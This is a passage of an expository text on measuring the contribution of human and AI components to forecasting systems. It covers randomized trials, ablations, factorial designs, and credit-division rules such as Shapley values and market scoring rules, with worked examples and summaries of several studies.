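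The analysis assumes that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change the person's behavior. It also assumes no spillover between cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted the data to first arrests to make the no-spillover assumption more plausible, and cite earlier evidence consistent with it. If judges learned the patterns in the formula's recommendations and applied them in cases without it, the trial would understate the formula's effect.

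The trial never used the formula alone to decide a case, so the data give only a range for how well it would have done. The range is narrow where the formula and the judges mostly agree, and it was narrow enough to show that the formula would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. Anyone can compute such a range afterwards for any rule, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge. It too made worse decisions than the judges.

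### AI assistants for human forecasters

Experimenters can avoid much of the spillover between questions by assigning each person to one condition for the whole study. In a preregistered trial, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) randomly assigned each participant to one of three AI assistants. In November 2023, the 991 participants who remained after exclusions forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar-rouble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea.

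Schoenegger and colleagues instructed one GPT-4-Turbo assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that they told not to forecast. They scored each forecast by its absolute distance from the true value, rescaled to make the questions comparable. Absolute error is improper for probabilities, but for a single number it rewards forecasters for reporting their median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

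| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4-Turbo groups did significantly better than the control group, by 0.21 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.28) with the superforecaster instructions and by 0.25 (0.17 to 0.32) with the overconfident ones. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, strongly influenced that comparison. Many participants may have confused computing power with the price of bitcoin. Without that question, people with the superforecaster assistant did significantly better than those with the overconfident one, though Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

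Random assignment supports the claim that the GPT-4-Turbo assistants caused the gain. But the trial measured that gain against a weaker assistant, so it doesn't show how people would have done without one. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could make people forecast worse than they would alone, though they think this is unlikely.

The trial also doesn't show why the assistants helped. When asked directly, the overconfident assistant was less accurate than the superforecaster assistant on all six questions. It overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecaster assistant. Yet people forecast more accurately with the overconfident assistant than with the control assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder, but the control assistant differed from the other two both in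 its underlying model and in whether it would give forecasts, so either difference could explain the result.

An assistant can help individuals without helping the group. Without the bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant reduced the average individual's error but raised the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. Its direct answers were too high on every question, and a median doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares. With the bitcoin question included, the same group had the best median forecast of the three groups, so six questions are too few to show whether the assistant helps or harms the group's forecast.

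### Running the system again without a component

If every component is software, an evaluator can run an ablation, which means running the whole system on the same questions with and without a component. The component's estimated contribution is the average difference in loss per question between the two runs. Luck largely cancels because both runs are scored against the same outcomes. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a contribution of 0.01 takes about 1,760 questions.

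*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several forecasting systems built around language models. Removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so a good score for one of the complete systems would not have been evidence that the language model helped.

Evaluators can also replace one component, such as a prompt, with another. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares the Brier losses of several models under many prompts with their losses under a control prompt. Before any correction for the number of prompts tested, six prompts seemed to improve the forecasts, and another, written by superforecasters, seemed to make them worse. The six that seemed to help still need to be tested on new questions.

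An ablation measures contribution only if every component that could react to the removal runs again. Replaying old outputs brings back the problem of the copied forecast. The second run must also have the same information as the first, since a system rerun months later with access to a search engine may find the outcomes. Language model outputs also vary from run to run, so the evaluator should run both versions several times.

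Removing a component carelessly can break the rest of the system. Suppose a program averages the forecasts of two models that use the same chart, and both give the correct probability, either 80% or 20%. The average has a loss of 0.16, as would either model alone. If an evaluator switches one model off and the program treats the missing forecast as 0%, the average falls to 40% or 10% and the loss rises to 0.245. The evaluator would then credit the missing model with the 0.085 difference, all of which comes from how the program handles a missing forecast.

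The result of even a clean ablation can depend on whether engineers retrain the remaining parts, which may learn to do the missing component's work. The result describes a sudden failure if they don't retrain, and a system designed from the start without the component if they do. The evaluator should say which kind of removal she means.

### Recombining independent judgments

An evaluator usually can't test people twice on the same question, because they remember it. But she can recombine their earlier answers if they gave them independently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks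 the tie without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues used over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests. Experiments had recorded what people decided after seeing the AI's advice. To simulate the alternative, the hybrid tree, the researchers paired the answers of people who had worked without advice. The hybrid tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

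The difference came from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| When the person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Correct with AI advice | Correct with an independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice that contradicted them usually kept their own answer, even when the advice was right. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The tree did better because the AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements.

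The tree differs from the advice arrangement in two ways. It keeps the judgments independent, and it brings in a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from having another opinion. An experiment could separate the two effects by also adding a second person to the advice arrangement. The simulation also assumes that tiebreakers would answer as they did when they judged ordinary cases. A dermatologist who knows that she sees only disputed cases might be more careful, or might guess what the dispute was about.

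A tiebreaker has to know something about the subject. In one dataset, people working on their own were right only 51.1% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive. On that dataset, the tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of the conditions tested.

### Varying several components at once

Removing one component at a time can't reveal that two of them are redundant. A factorial design tests every combination. With two components there are four versions of the system, and an evaluator assigns questions to them at random or runs all four on every question. For the two models that read the same chart and the two people who each see one light switch, the expected Brier losses are:

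| Components A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that read the same chart | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| People who each see one switch | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The effect of adding a component depends on whether the other one is present, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaged over both conditions, the effect is 0.045 for each model and 0.125 for each person. In a randomized design with equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many questions as detecting an average effect of the same size.

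In Schoenegger and colleagues' trial, the control group had a weak model that was not allowed to forecast, and the other groups had a strong model that was allowed to. A factorial version would add one group with a strong model that refuses to forecast and another with a weak model that forecasts, to test whether each of these also helps people.

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested three of the four combinations using prediction markets on whether other researchers could replicate published findings. For 15 findings in economics, sociology and psychology, they ran one market with human traders, one with trading programs and one with both. They report average absolute errors. We used their final prices to calculate Brier losses of 0.244 for people alone, 0.262 for programs alone and 0.258 for both together.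 Forecasting 50% every time would have given 0.25.

On this measure, adding programs to the human market raised the loss by 0.014. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.13, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the programs helped. Chakravorti and colleagues emphasize the hybrid market's success in sociology, where its average absolute error was 0.424, compared with 0.536 for people alone. Almost all of that gain came from one finding, which replicated. Human traders had given it a 23% chance of replicating, and the hybrid market had given it 77%.

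A person's contribution can also depend on the type of question. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) ran a field experiment on retail demand forecasts. Human intervention added most to the machine's forecasts at long horizons with low uncertainty, and least at short horizons with high uncertainty. A company that measured its planners' contribution on one mix of products and applied the result to another could therefore be badly wrong, even if the original experiment was perfect.

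A factorial design relies on the same assumptions about spillover, adaptation and replacement as the simpler designs, and they must hold for every combination. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten components, and most of those would be systems nobody would ever use. Evaluators often test only some combinations, which requires assuming that certain interactions are negligible. If redundancy or synergy is the main concern, that assumption may exclude the interactions they are looking for.

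### Better forecasts and lower sales

A component can reduce forecast error without helping the organization that uses it. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, studied over 1.4 million forecasting decisions from 69 months at a bakery company that introduced an AI system to forecast sales. Employees soon relied on the system, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger when employees overrode it. The system was meant to reduce overproduction, and Chakravorti and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in waste. But the forecasts became lower over time, and sales fell too.

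A forecast can limit the outcome that people later use to score it. Suppose a shop's customers want 80, 100 or 120 loaves, each on a third of days. If the shop forecasts and bakes 100, it sells 93 and throws away 7 on average. If it forecasts and bakes 80, it sells all 80 every day. The forecast of 80 then matches recorded sales perfectly, because the records leave out the customers who left without bread.

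This also complicates the finding about overrides. If an employee raises the system's forecast and the shop bakes more bread, nobody can observe what sales would have been with less. Employees who override may also have aims other than low error. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed nearly a million decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed staff. Bakers deliberately overruled the forecasts, partly because they could see and sense things on the spot that the system could not detect, and partly for reasons of craft that had little to do with efficiency.

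Fahse and Schmitt's study uses operating records from around the time the system arrived, so other changes over those years may explain some of the decline in sales. A chain could test this by introducing such a system first in randomly chosen shops and comparing profits and unmet demand as well as forecast errors.

### Dividing the credit

Experiments with several components produce a list of losses for different versions of the system. To pay the owners of those components, or to rank them, someone has to turn that list into one number for each. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in expected loss when the set of components $S$ is running, compared with none. The leave-one-out value of component $i$ is

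$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

where $N$ is the full set. It is the causal contribution of $i$ when everything else is in place.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine that the components join one at a time, and credit each with the improvement at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{earlier components and } i)-v(\text{earlier components})\Big].$$

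Here $n$ is the number of components. With two redundant models, whichever joins first gets 0.09 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.045. With the two switches, the person who joins second gets 0.25, so each person has a Shapley value of 0.125.

| | Total improvement | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant models | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 |
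| Two people with one switch each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, which leave-one-out values generally don't. With two components, the Shapley value equals the average effect from a balanced factorial experiment, but with more components the two can differ. For example, if three models read the same chart and the total improvement is 0.09, each has a Shapley value of 0.03. Each model's average effect in the factorial experiment is only 0.0225, because it helps only when both others are absent, which is one of their four possible combinations.

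The department can't rely on either rule to decide what to buy. Suppose each redundant model costs as much as a 0.03 reduction in loss is worth. Both Shapley values exceed that cost, which suggests keeping both models, and both leave-one-out values are below it, which suggests dropping both. The best choice is to keep exactly one, for a net gain of 0.06. Now suppose each person who watches a switch costs the equivalent of a 0.15 reduction in loss. Each leave-one-out value exceeds that cost, but together the two people cost 0.30 and reduce loss by only 0.25, so the department should employ neither. In both cases, it can find the best choice by comparing the four versions of the system, without dividing the credit.

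### Paying for each change in the forecast

The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to divide payments as the forecasts arrive. A sponsor posts an opening forecast $p_0$. Each participant in turn may replace the current forecast $p_{t-1}$ with a new one $p_t$, and once the outcome $y$ is known, the participant receives

$$L(p_{t-1},y)-L(p_t,y),$$

the old forecast's loss minus the new one's. If the result is negative, the participant pays the sponsor. The payments for successive changes cancel except at the ends, so the sponsor pays a total of $L(p_0,y)-L(p_T,y)$, where $p_T$ is the final forecast. This is exactly the improvement from the opening forecast to the closing one. With the Brier loss and an opening forecast of 50%, the sponsor can never pay more than 0.25 in total. Chakravorti and colleagues' markets used the version based on the logarithmic loss.

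Suppose the opening forecast for frost is 50% and a trader who has read the chart correctly believes 80%. If she changes the forecast to 80%, she gains 0.21 if it freezes and loses 0.39 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 0.09. She can't change the loss of the forecast she replaces, so if she moves only once, she does best by reporting honestly. A second trader with the same chart earns nothing, so the first trader receives the whole payment even if the second would have made the same change without her.

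Traders who see one switch each do worse. The first trader's honest forecast that the light is on is 50% whatever position her switch is in, so she doesn't move the price and the second trader learns nothing from it. Neither earns anything, and the loss stays at 0.25 although together they know the answer. If the first trader tells the second what she sees, he can move the forecast to certainty and collect the whole 0.25. She has no reason to tell him unless he shares the payment.

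If participants go in random order and each can use everything the earlier ones knew, the rule's expected payments equal their Shapley values, which are 0.045 for each redundant model and 0.125 for each person with a switch. In a real market, the fastest trader goes first, so the rule rewards speed as well as information.

Traders who can move more than once may also profit from misleading others. Suppose the trader who believes 80% first moves the forecast to 20%, and someone who trusts her moves it to 10%. If she then corrects it to 80%, her expected total is 0.22, compared with 0.09 if she had moved straight to 80%. The extra 0.13 comes from the person who followed her.

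### Is the division of credit a fact or a convention?

No experiment could show whether a redundant model deserves a credit of 0, 0.045 or, if it arrived first, 0.09, because all three figures follow from the same four expected losses. People who disagree about the credit may agree completely about how the system would behave with and without each model. A natural objection, then, is that evaluators divide credit by convention rather than discover the right division.

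A theorem shows that Shapley's rule is the only one that always divides the whole improvement, gives equal credit to interchangeable components, gives nothing to a component that never makes a difference, and gives the same result whether someone divides the credit for two sets of questions separately or together. The theorem supports using the rule only if there is reason to want all four conditions. A department that wants to know how much of the improvement it would lose without one component, for example, has no reason to require that the components' values add up to the total.

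The result also depends on what counts as a component. Suppose two companies supply the redundant models and share the 0.09 equally. If one company registers a second copy of its model, the three interchangeable components get 0.03 each, and that company's share rises from 0.045 to 0.06 even though the forecasts haven't changed.

The objection holds for the division of credit, but not for the values being divided. An experiment can show whether the loss is 0.16 or 0.25 when both models are turned off. The evaluator still has to choose a scoring rule, a set of questions and a replacement for the missing components, but once she has stated these choices, the losses don't depend on how anyone wants to share the credit.

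Some conventions also suit a given purpose better than others. Paying each component's owner its leave-one-out value gives the owner a reason to improve the joint forecast, because the owner's pay rises by as much as the system's expected loss falls. Under this rule, the department would pay the two people with switches a total of 0.50 for an improvement of 0.25. It would pay the suppliers of the redundant models nothing, and the loss would rise by 0.09 once both withdrew for lack of pay.
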